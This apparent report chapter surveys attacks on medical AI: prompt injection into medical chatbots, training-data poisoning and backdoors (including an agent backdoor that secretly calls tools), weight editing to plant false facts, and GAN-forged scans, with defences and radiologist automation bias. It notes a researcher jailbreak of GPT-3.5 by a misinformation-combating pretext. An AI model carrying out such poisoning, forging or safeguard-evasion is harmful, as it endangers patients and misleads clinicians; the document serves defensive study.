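Patients who ask a chatbot for advice may have no doctor to check the answer. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated 216 conversations between patients and three small commercial models, half of which included an injection. Some injections adapted to the patient's situation, and others cited invented studies or guidelines. The models recommended an unsuitable treatment in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in four of the 108 conversations without an injection. When the simulated patient asked a follow-up question two turns later, the bad advice persisted in 75 of the attacked conversations.

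In October 2025 the researchers tested the most dangerous scenario on three leading models, simulating malicious code in the patient's browser. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman in all five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. These 15 runs of a single scenario show that the attack can work on such models, but give little indication of how often it would work elsewhere.

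The broadest test of later models uses 10,932 medical questions. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added one false sentence supporting a wrong answer and counted how often a model abandoned an answer it had previously got right. The average over 11 model configurations was 51.5%. GPT-5.4 abandoned correct answers in 36.1% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 65.0%, although Gemini was slightly more accurate on the original questions. False claims attributed to an authority such as a guideline had the highest success rate, at 69.5%. The models could not look anything up, however, and a doctor in the same position might also defer to a guideline. When the models also saw a true sentence supporting the right answer, the average fell to 18.7%, and the stronger commercial models stayed below 10%. An attacker who controls only one of several documents may therefore succeed less often.

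These tests differ too much to show a trend, but Zhang and colleagues tested two generations of Gemini on the same clips. When the question included a false statement, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept about 35% of its normal accuracy and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 56%. Newer models have also become good at ignoring irrelevant text. When Restrepo and colleagues added five unrelated reports, such as one on a knee X-ray, the accuracy of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro fell by at most two percentage points. Relevant false statements written in an official tone still often mislead models. The companies have released newer models since these tests.

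### Which defences help?

The simplest defence is to add an instruction to the prompt. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues added a sentence reminding the models to follow the highest ethical standards. This cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not significantly help the other three models. In the pen-mark study, telling the models to look only at the tissue and ignore labels did not significantly change their accuracy on mislabelled slides.

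A hospital could instead filter the input. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking video frames for embedded text before the model processes them. On pathology slides, such a check would raise many false alarms. If 18% of slides have pen marks and two thirds of those include readable text, a filter that blocked every slide with writing would block about one ordinary slide in eight. Masking the writing would avoid these false alarms, as long as the mask did not cover the tissue.

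Filtering written records is harder. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) compared several defences on medical exam questions, using eight kinds of injected passage, two written as commands and six as persuasion. The table shows results for a system that uses either a single model or a team of models for each case, depending on its complexity. One version of the system was built on Qwen3.8-27B and the other on Llama-3.3-70B.

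| Defence | Successful attacks, Qwen | Successful attacks, Llama | Accuracy without an attack, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% | 81.4% |
| Warning in the instructions | 18.7% | 61.1% | 78.8% |
| Markers around the record | 27.8% | 62.0% | 80.2% |
| Detector that blocks suspicious records (PromptGuard 2) | 18.7% | 36.3% | 81.4% |
| Filter that removes injected text (PromptArmor) | 15.0% | 23.9% | 80.4% |
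| Model trained to follow only trusted instructions (Meta-SecAlign) | not tested | 54.7% | 61.9% |
| Check of each judgement against the patient's findings | 3.7% | 7.4% | 81.2% |

Markers and special training are the most direct attempts to separate instructions from data, and they barely helped. The training also lowered accuracy on untouched cases by almost 20 percentage points. The best filter did better on these passages, but it detects instructions, and it flagged none of the persuasive texts in two other collections. In one case, a single note that cited expert consensus and contained no instructions changed the system's advice for a newborn exposed to HIV from preventive medication to reassurance.

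Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, also had mixed results when they tested defenses on 13 open models. Using a small model to remove instructions from the user's message cut severely harmful answers from 86.6% to 68.7% on Llama-3.1-70B. Cleaning the retrieved documents cut the rate from 26.6% to 15.6% on one medical model, MedGemma 27B, but raised it from 64.1% to 75.0% on another, MMed-Llama. Telling the models to put the developer's instructions first helped some and made others worse. The absolute rates are probably too high, because the AI judge gave unusable ratings in more than a quarter of cases and the researchers counted those as harmful.

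Adding a second model gives little protection if it reads the same manipulated material. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues had a second copy of each model look for malicious content and correct the first answer, but this did not help Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. Sakib and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often against a team of Llama models (60.9%) than against a single one (52.2%), because every member of the team read the same injected note.

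Comparing the answers of two different programs has a similar weakness. Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, built a system that judges whether a skin lesion is cancerous in two ways, by finding similar past images and by asking a vision-language model. They wrote a false diagnosis in faint text over the lesion. When the system cropped the photograph to the lesion before searching for similar images, both methods gave the same wrong answer in 55% of cases. Disagreement between them revealed only 29% of the cases in which at least one was wrong, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match.

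Sakib and colleagues designed the defence in the last row of the table, which gives the second check different evidence. One model sorts the record's sentences into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations. Another model checks whether any judgement supports the system's answer. If one does, a further check tests every judgement against the findings and medical knowledge, and removes those that fail. The system then answers again. When the researchers didn't separate findings from judgements, the injected note served as evidence for itself, and the expert-consensus attack succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases instead of 10%. The defence costs about $2 per 1,000 records.

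An attacker who could see each answer and rewrite the text up to five times still got past the defence in 27% to 35% of cases. The defence also discards some true advice that the model cannot confirm. On the hardest questions, adding a true statement that supported the right answer raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the defence, but only to 52% with it. The defence accepts the findings as given, so a forged blood test result would pass. The tests used exam questions, which are much shorter and tidier than real records.

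Hauke and colleagues used a program to translate a model's internal activity into plain language, then had a second model check the translation for signs of an attack. In one test, hidden text in discharge letters made Gemma-3-27B leave out diseases. The second model detected 49 of 50 attacks from the translation but only two from Gemma's answers, and it wrongly flagged one of 50 clean cases. Another attack used control tokens, the special markers that structure a model's input, to promote a particular drug. Gemma recommended the drug in all 50 cases, but the second model detected only seven of the attacks. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which a hospital using a commercial chatbot does not have.

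Hospitals can also limit what a misled model can do. In Behrends's report, Kelly recommends that when an AI agent reads a document, its permissions drop to those of the document's author. An agent that had read a letter from an outside clinic could then no longer open other patients' files or send data elsewhere. This would contain a theft of records but not prevent a wrong diagnosis, because the model needs no special permission to give a wrong answer.

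## How much corrupted training data does it take to change a diagnosis?

An altered scan or a planted note usually misleads a model about one patient. Someone who corrupts the training data once, long before the model reaches a clinic, can affect every later patient who meets the attacker's criteria. Security researchers call this data poisoning. In experiments on language models, a few hundred to a few thousand corrupted items were enough to change a model's behaviour. Many of those experiments planted something simpler than a false diagnosis, and none attacked a product in clinical use.

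Attackers have three main methods. They can mislabel training images, for example by marking pneumonia X-rays as healthy. They can publish false medical text on web pages that companies may collect to train language models. Or they can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of an X-ray or an odd phrase in a note.

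### How a model learns a trigger

To plant the white-square backdoor, the attacker takes some X-rays that show pneumonia, adds the square to each and labels them healthy. The simple model used earlier to explain adversarial examples, which adds up weighted inputs, shows what happens next. Suppose that it scores X-rays for pneumonia and that one of its inputs is 1 if the square is present and 0 if it is not. After each training image, the procedure changes the weight on that input by

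−(learning rate) × (predicted probability − label) × (input value)

where the label is 1 for pneumonia and 0 for healthy. For an X-ray without the square, the input value is 0 and the weight does not move. Each poisoned X-ray pushes the weight down, because the model predicts some chance of pneumonia and the label says there is none. Eventually the weight is negative enough to outweigh every sign of pneumonia in the image. The poisoned X-rays also push the weights for real signs of pneumonia the wrong way, but thousands of clean X-rays push them back.

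A hospital that tests this model on ordinary patients will find nothing wrong, because none of their X-rays has the square. Testers also cannot try every possible trigger. A patch of five by five pixels, each black or white, has more than 33 million versions, and a trigger can also take other forms.

In this model, a large clean dataset offers no protection, because training on clean images never corrects the weight on the square. But real networks use the same parameters for many features, so training on clean images can gradually weaken a backdoor.

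### False articles in The Pile

The best-known medical experiment used false text and no trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of text for training language models. Most of its medical content comes from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of research papers, but a significant part comes from ordinary web pages that nobody checks. NYU Langone, the hospital where the senior researcher is a neurosurgeon, describes how an attacker could hide false articles in a web page's invisible code before a scheduled collection of training data. One invented study was about the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

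Alber and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write the articles, getting past its safeguards by telling it that the work would help to combat misinformation. Generating 50,000 articles cost less than $100. They then replaced part of the training text with these articles and trained language models on it from scratch. They replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text for models with 1.3 billion parameters, and as little as 0.001% for models with 4 billion.

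To judge the harm, reviewers read hundreds of passages in which poisoned and clean models continued a short opening, such as the name of a drug or operation followed by "risks" or "treatment". The smallest share of corrupted training data that significantly increased harmful passages was 0.001%. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that at this level, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. The increase is modest, but the text for such an attack would cost only a few dollars.

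The poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on standard tests, including three sets of medical questions. These tests cover all of medicine, so a model can probably give bad advice on a few poisoned topics without losing many points. Three common remedies failed to reduce the harm significantly: telling the model to follow the evidence, giving it relevant PubMed abstracts, and training it further on 16,407 medical questions with answers. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the first two remedies might work better on a chatbot.

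The team had more success with a filter on the model's output. GPT-4 breaks each passage into simple claims, such as that a drug treats a disease. The filter then looks for each claim in a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 links between 21,706 medical concepts, and flags claims without a match as potentially harmful. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. The F1 score, which combines those two figures, was 85.7%.

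The filter would raise many more false alarms in ordinary use than in the test. Its overall accuracy was 78.1%. Together, this and the earlier figures imply that about seven in ten test passages were harmful and that the filter flagged more than half of the harmless ones. If 50 of every 1,000 answers were harmful, it would catch about 46 of them and flag more than 500 harmless ones.

### A fixed share or a fixed number?

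A tiny share of a large training set can be a lot of text. In a set of 300 billion tokens, 0.001% is 3 million tokens, or 5,000 articles of the average length that Alber and colleagues used. If an attacker always needed the same share, developers could make poisoning harder by collecting more data.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as models and their training sets grow. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models more training text, as developers normally do, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then several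 hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write normally until it saw the trigger and then produce gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 (about 420,000 tokens) at every model size tested, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The table compares those 250 documents with what an attacker would need to reach a 0.001% share using 600-token articles. The last row extends the calculation to a model size that the team did not test.

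| Training set | Articles needed for a 0.001% share | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 200 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens | 4,300 | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 167,000 | 0.000004% |

Poisoning a very large model takes wide access if success depends on the share of training data corrupted, but if it depends on the number of corrupted samples, the same small batch works at any size. Larger datasets would then be easier to attack, because they draw on more websites or hospitals, any one of which could supply the batch. Spot checks would also be less useful. If 250 of 10,000 training images were poisoned, a random check of 1,000 images would find about 25 of them. If the same 250 were among a million images, the check would have only a 22% chance of finding any.

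Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

A later experiment supports the finding but suggests that more complicated behaviour needs more examples. In *SilentCall* (2026), the backdoor made an AI agent secretly use a tool, such as a program it can run. Across 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. It never took hold with fewer than 750 examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and it did so often only with about 1,000 or more.

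*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also warns against reading too much into the figure of 250, because the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish and the models were much smaller than the leading ones. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the safety training that companies give a chatbot before release. In one of their experiments, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

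The amount of poisoned text an attacker needs may follow a different rule for false medical facts than for backdoors. Clean text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so it doesn't contradict the poisoned documents. But a false article about vaccines competes with many true ones. The attacker may therefore need a certain share of the text on that topic, which would make a rarely mentioned drug an easier target than a common vaccine. Alber and colleagues did not test this, because they varied the share of false text and never held the number of false articles fixed while the training set grew.

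### Could an attacker get the data in?

Tampering with web-scraped training data is cheap. Some image collections are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy expired addresses and put new pictures there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that about $60 would be enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. An attacker can also plant poisoned data by posting in the comment sections of other people's websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that this is feasible, but stress that developers filter web pages before training and that researchers must estimate how much of the poison gets through.

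Most scans for a diagnostic model come from hospitals, so an insider is the more likely attacker. Radiology technicians, laboratory staff and research coordinators add to training data as part of their jobs, as Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*. They drew on 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise medical AI systems, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. They estimate that a hospital would often take 6 to 12 months to notice the poisoning, partly because privacy rules discourage staff from searching for patterns across patients' records.

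These numbers are weaker evidence about diagnostic models than they appear. For medical imaging, they come mainly from studies from 2018 and 2019 that did not use medical scans. The eight attacks that Abtahi and colleagues describe are hypothetical, and the detection times are expert judgement. However, healthy scans often far outnumber diseased ones, which could make attacks easier. *RPP* (2026) reports that in extremely unbalanced datasets, poisoning 0.3% of the samples can give an attack a success rate above 95%.

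### Tampering with a finished model

An attacker who has a copy of a finished model does not need to corrupt the original training data. Hospitals that want to keep records on their own computers often start from a free model adapted by someone else, who may have added something harmful.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned several models on summaries of 1,000 real discharge notes. Each note had a normal answer and a harmful one. The harmful answer argued against a Covid-19 vaccine, ordered unnecessary tests, or added ibuprofen and the blood thinner warfarin to the prescription, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. The researchers then tested the models on about 200 new notes.

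| Recommendation | GPT-4o, normal answers | GPT-4o, harmful answers | Llama-3.3 70B, normal answers | Llama-3.3 70B, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

The GPT-4o model with the anti-vaccine training scored 78.9% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 81.9% for the clean version. For the other two attacks, the scores differed by little more than one percentage point. The harmful models' answers also included plausible reasons for their advice. Some recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease or an MRI for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

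Yang and colleagues found that this attack needs a lot of poisoned data. The models grew steadily more harmful as the poisoned share rose, and for CT scans and X-rays the effect levelled off only at around 75%. This may not contradict the finding that a few hundred examples are enough, because the training set always contained 1,000 notes, so the number of poisoned notes rose with their share. The attack also had no trigger, so the training data contained both normal and harmful answers to the same question about the same kind of note, and every normal answer directly counteracted the harmful ones.

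Weight editing needs no poisoned dataset at all. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, changed 1.1% of a language model's weights to insert a false fact. Their method treats one layer of the model as a memory. A list of numbers k, the key, represents a subject such as insulin. The layer multiplies it by a table of weights W to produce a second list, v, which represents what the model associates with insulin. The attacker calculates the list v′ that would lead to the false statement and then changes W so that k produces v′. In simplified form, the change is

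(v′ − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying the new table by k gives exactly v′. If another subject's key is perpendicular to k, multiplying it by the added term gives zero, so the model's answer for that subject stays the same. For example, if the key for insulin is (1, 0) and the key for aspirin is (0, 1), editing insulin changes only the first column of W, and aspirin uses only the second. Real keys overlap, so the full formula includes a correction that limits the damage to other subjects.

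Han and colleagues tried this with 1,025 false biomedical statements, such as that insulin treats low blood sugar. The models became much more likely to complete a sentence with the false claim, even when the researchers reworded the sentence. The models' general ability to predict text did not change. In a separate test with false statements based on medical licensing questions, Llama-3 8B changed its answer 36% of the time. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest ones.

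### Hiding the damage in one group of patients

An attacker can also use a patient's sex or age as the trigger. Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, trained a model to find signs of pneumonia in a collection of 26,684 chest X-rays. In each experiment they chose one group by sex, age or both, and relabelled between 5% and 100% of that group's pneumonia cases as healthy, without altering any images. Models can often infer a patient's sex and approximate age from an X-ray, so this one could learn to apply a different standard to the chosen group.

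The result was underdiagnosis, where the model called patients with the disease healthy. The researchers measured how much the gap between the targeted group's rate of missed cases and the overall rate grew as they changed more labels. A score of zero means the gap didn't grow. Attacks scored 3.91 on women, 3.85 on patients under 20, and only 0.94 on patients aged 40 to 60. The attack on girls and women under 20 failed, with a score of −0.18. Some attacks also affected similar patients. For example, targeting people aged 60 to 80 raised the rate of missed cases among those aged 40 to 60.

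The bias persisted in X-rays from other hospitals. The score for women was 3.18 on one outside collection and 3.12 on another. A hospital that tested such a model on its own patients would therefore still encounter the bias, but could detect it by counting missed cases separately for men and women.

As with the mammogram model, overall sensitivity can hide the damage, especially when the affected group is small. Suppose a test includes 200 pneumonia patients, ten of them under 20. If an attack cuts the number of those ten that the model finds from nine to three, overall sensitivity falls only from 90% to 87%, which could be due to chance.

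Kulkarni and colleagues call the attack undetectable in the sense that overall performance does not reveal it. Results broken down by age and sex would reveal it if each group had enough patients, but the researchers had too few patients over 80 to report results for that group. Even if a breakdown did reveal the bias, people could mistake it for accidental bias.

### Checking the data, the labels and the model

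Data provenance records show who supplied each scan, label or document and when. A developer who discovers a bad contributor can use them to remove everything from that source and retrain the model. The records do not show whether an approved technician has entered false labels. Building a model in-house does not solve this problem either, as Abtahi and colleagues note, because the hospital's own staff supply the data and the developers usually start from someone else's model.

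For a finished model, Han and colleagues suggest comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file. A hospital can compute the hash of its copy and compare it with the one the original developer published. This check is easy and would reveal whether a third party had edited the weights. It cannot show that the original was clean, and it doesn't help with a version that someone has openly fine-tuned, because those weights are supposed to differ from the original.

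Label audits work best against attacks like the one on chest X-rays. Suppose a group of patients has 1,000 X-rays, 200 of them with pneumonia, and an attacker relabels half of those 200 as healthy. Of the 900 X-rays now labelled healthy, 100 are wrong. A radiologist who rechecked 200 of the 900 would find about 22 cases of pneumonia. Abtahi and colleagues put ordinary disagreement between radiologists at 3% to 5%, which would produce only six to ten disagreements in a sample that size. The audit must sample each group separately, because in a random sample of the whole collection the wrong labels could be hard to tell from ordinary errors. This takes radiologists' time and requires a dataset that records age and sex.

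Defending against a backdoor requires searching for its trigger. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o reword each question before the poisoned model answered it, which reduced the success of the fine-tuning attack by an average of 43% on GPT-4o and 17% on Llama-3.3. When the attacker included reworded questions in the training data, the reduction was only 10% on GPT-4o, and there was none on Llama. They also found that heavily poisoned models had larger weights than clean ones, but a hospital with only one copy of a model has nothing to compare it with.

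Other methods look for the poisoned samples themselves. Kulkarni and colleagues cite an earlier test of three such methods on a related label attack. Two failed, and the third, SPECTRE, had moderate to high success. The method in *RPP* is mathematically guaranteed to detect any poisoned sample whose trigger exceeds a calculated size. Smaller triggers could escape detection, but the attacks tested with them mostly worked poorly.

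*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) reports that, in tests on language models, a defender could learn to recognise inputs containing the trigger from about as many labelled examples as the attacker needed to plant the backdoor. Getting those examples is difficult because the defender must already know some inputs that set off the backdoor or have a way to search the model for likely triggers.

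Much of this research also assumes that the developer is honest. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly tested defences with at most 5% of the data poisoned, because an outside attacker has to stay hidden. A malicious developer could poison all of it, and hospitals would not see the training data. Switching to another supplier's model may not remove the problem. *BAPLe++* (2026) found that backdoors built on one medical foundation model can carry over to others, so one poisoned component could affect many hospitals.

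## Would a doctor notice a forged scan or a wrong AI answer?

Hospitals cannot fully check a model's training data, and the defences against altered scans and planted text all have gaps. The usual reply is that a doctor checks the result before anyone acts on it. That check could fail if somebody has forged the scan to add or remove a tumour, or if the scan is genuine but the model gives a wrong answer and the doctor accepts it. Researchers have tested doctors in both situations, mostly with stored images and written cases.

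### How software adds or erases a tumour

A forged scan can fool the doctor as well as the model because, unlike an adversarial example, it changes the visible anatomy. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) showed in *CT-GAN* how to forge three-dimensional CT scans of the lungs automatically.

Their method uses a generative adversarial network, which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces fake images, and the discriminator estimates how likely each image in a mix of real and fake ones is to be real. Training makes the discriminator better at telling them apart and the generator better at producing fakes that the discriminator rates as real. The attacker then keeps only the generator.

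A whole lung scan can have more than 157 million points, far too many for such a network to produce at once, so the program changes only a small part of it:

1. It picks a place in the lung to add a tumour, or finds the largest nodule (a small lump) to erase.
2. It cuts out a block of tissue around that place, scales it to a cube with 32 points along each side, and blanks out a smaller cube in the middle.
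3. The generator fills the blank so that it fits the surrounding tissue.
4. The program returns the block to its original scale, adds grain that resembles the scanner's own noise, and blends the block back into the scan.

The researchers trained one generator to add tumours, using 169 nodules between 10 and 16 mm across, large enough to suggest cancer. They trained another to erase tumours, using harmless nodules under 3 mm. The scans came from a free public collection of 888, and each generator took 26 hours to train on one graphics card. The program alters a scan in milliseconds without human help, so malware could run it before a radiologist reads the scan. In a covert security test, the team attached a device to a CT scanner in a working hospital, then intercepted and altered scans on the hospital's network.

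Forgers no longer need to train their own model, because commercial image generators can draw an X-ray from a typed description or add a disease to a real X-ray that the user supplies.

### What radiologists noticed

Mirsky and colleagues asked three radiologists, with two to seven years of experience, to diagnose 80 lung scans without telling them that 60 were forgeries. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours. They missed it in 81 of 90 readings (90%) of scans with erased tumours, although the paper's introduction gives 94%. They judged that a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

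The researchers then explained the attack and showed the radiologists 20 more scans. According to the paper's introduction, added tumours still fooled them 60% of the time and erased tumours 87% of the time, but the results section gives 70% and 90%. By both sets of figures, the warning helped more with added tumours, perhaps because a suspicious radiologist can inspect a fake tumour, while an erased one leaves only ordinary-looking lung.

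The researchers also tried a cruder forgery, pasting real tumours from other patients into ten scans. One of the radiologists recognised all ten as fakes, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. The pasted tumours cut across airways and had noise that didn't match the rest of the image.

The forged scans misled an AI model at least as often as they misled the radiologists. The model, which had won a $1 million lung cancer competition, reported cancer in all 30 patients whose scans had tumours added and missed it in 26 of the 30 whose tumours had been erased from the scans.

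Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, ran a similar experiment with mammograms from 1,284 women in Pittsburgh. They trained a model to detect breast cancer, then forged its test images by adding or removing cancerous tissue. Among images the model had first classified correctly, the forgeries fooled it in 251 of 363 cases (69.1%). Removing cancer worked more often (42 of 44 images) than adding it (209 of 319). The model had missed the cancer in 30 of the 74 unaltered images that showed it, so the results may not apply to a more accurate model.

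Five breast radiologists then judged whether 436 images were real or fake, without having to make a diagnosis. Half were fake. Afterwards, the researchers showed the radiologists 100 real images beside their forged versions and tested them again on 440 new images.

| Radiologist's experience | Fakes recognised, before training | Fakes recognised, after training | Real images accepted, before training | Real images accepted, after training |
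|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

The radiologists recognised between 29% and 71% of the fakes before training. Their overall accuracy, which also counts the real images, ranged from 53% to 82%. Training clearly helped only the radiologist with 12 years of experience. The one with 13 years recognised more fakes but also mistook more real images for fakes, so overall accuracy did not improve. The least experienced radiologist became worse at recognising fakes.

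### X-rays from a chatbot

By 2025, a general chatbot could produce convincing X-rays. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a test of 17 radiologists from six countries on 264 X-rays, half of them fake. ChatGPT generated some of the fakes, and RoentGen, a Stanford model for chest X-rays, generated the rest.

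The radiologists first rated the quality of the ChatGPT fakes and matching real X-rays and gave diagnoses, without knowing the purpose of the study. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 (41%) said some images looked AI-generated. That figure is a share of radiologists, not of images, although MedBound Times' *AI-Generated X-Rays Fool Radiologists and Chatbots* reports that radiologists correctly identified fakes only 41% of the time.

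Once they knew about the fakes, the radiologists told the ChatGPT images from real ones with an average accuracy of 75%, where guessing would give 50%. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92% and did not depend on years of experience. The study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, gives an accuracy of 70% on the RoentGen images. It also reports that GPT-4o, which had made the ChatGPT images, scored 85% at recognising them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56%.

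The fakes often looked too perfect, with very smooth bones, straight spines, symmetrical lungs and clean fractures. These clues may disappear as generators improve. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer image generators from OpenAI and Google. Four radiologists viewed 1,280 fake chest X-rays and 320 real ones, each meant to show one of four conditions, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. They correctly identified 45.0% of the fakes and 92.4% of the real images.

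The radiologists recognised 56.1% of the fakes when the generator had only a written description, but 34.0% when it also had a healthy X-ray from a real person of the same sex and similar age. The real X-ray probably gave the fakes natural anatomy and texture.

With that accuracy, a radiologist's suspicion would be an unreliable sign of forgery. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 X-rays in a hospital were forged. Radiologists as accurate as those in this study would catch 45 of them and wrongly suspect about 7,600 genuine ones. Fewer than one suspicion in 100 would be correct, so a busy department would soon stop investigating them.

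Radiologists in a hospital have information that these tests left out. Zhou and colleagues point out that a patient's history and earlier scans can expose an image invented from scratch. These records help less when a tumour has been added to the patient's own scan, because the rest of the anatomy still matches the older images. Radiologists also expect to find new tumours in some of the patients they screen.

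### What would signing a scan prevent?

Mirsky and colleagues recommend that hospitals sign images digitally when they take them, as does the 2026 X-ray study. The scanner computes a hash of the image and combines it with a private key, a secret number, to make a signature. Only someone with the private key can make a new signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

A toy version of RSA, a common signature method, shows how a signature can reveal a forged scan. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If the hash of a scan is 4, the scanner calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides it by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The radiologist's software calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides that by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If a forger changes the scan so that its hash becomes 5, the signature no longer matches, and the forger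 needs the private key to make a new one. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

A signature made at the scanner would reveal some kinds of tampering but not others:

| What happens | Would the signature reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone edits a scan in the archive or on the network | Yes, if the viewing software checks |
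| Someone uploads an X-ray from an image generator | Yes, if the hospital rejects unsigned images |
| Someone files a genuine scan under another patient's name | Only if the signature covers the name |
| Malware in the scanner edits the image before signing | No |
| A model gives a wrong answer about a genuine scan | No |

If a signature covers both the image and the patient's name, a hospital breaks it by removing the name before sharing the scan for research. Compressing the image can also break it. The hospital then needs a trusted system to sign the new version, and an attacker who took over that system could sign forgeries.

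The DICOM specification for signatures dates from 2001. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues reported that they had never seen an archive use signatures, though some archive vendors offered the feature. A vendor with more than 2,000 installations told them that its hospitals did not even encrypt the traffic between scanners and archives, because encryption was "not common practice". Hospitals may have improved since then. For signatures to be useful, hospitals also need valid certificates, which show who owns each key, and viewing software that warns the radiologist when a check fails.

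A watermark is a faint pattern hidden in the pixels. If someone edits part of the image, the pattern breaks there, so a watermark can show where the change is, while a signature on the whole file shows only that something has changed. If someone copies the image out of the DICOM file, the watermark stays with it but the signature is lost.

A watermark changes the pixels, and Mirsky and colleagues warn that the added noise may interfere with diagnosis. They found no medical product that used one in 2019. A watermark that breaks at the slightest change can reveal a small forgery, but it also causes false alarms when a hospital compresses an image. A sturdier one avoids those alarms but may not reveal the forgery. Signatures therefore seem better for scans that stay inside a hospital's systems. Watermarks may be more useful for labelling the output of image generators, although a forger could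 choose a generator that adds none.

If an image is unsigned, software can look for traces of editing instead. Some of these programs check whether the noise is consistent across a photograph, because each camera leaves its own pattern. Mirsky and colleagues tried one on their forged CT scans, and it did not work without modification. A CT scanner calculates its image from many separate X-ray measurements, which changes the noise.

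### When the scan is genuine and the AI is wrong

A doctor who sees a genuine scan has the evidence needed to correct the model, but may still follow its advice. This tendency to favour suggestions from an automated system is called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

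| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, gave mammograms the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

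These figures probably overstate the problem in clinics. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the AI was simulated, so the study measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a product in use. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. The study compared correct advice with wrong advice, so part of the gap may come from correct advice helping the radiologists.

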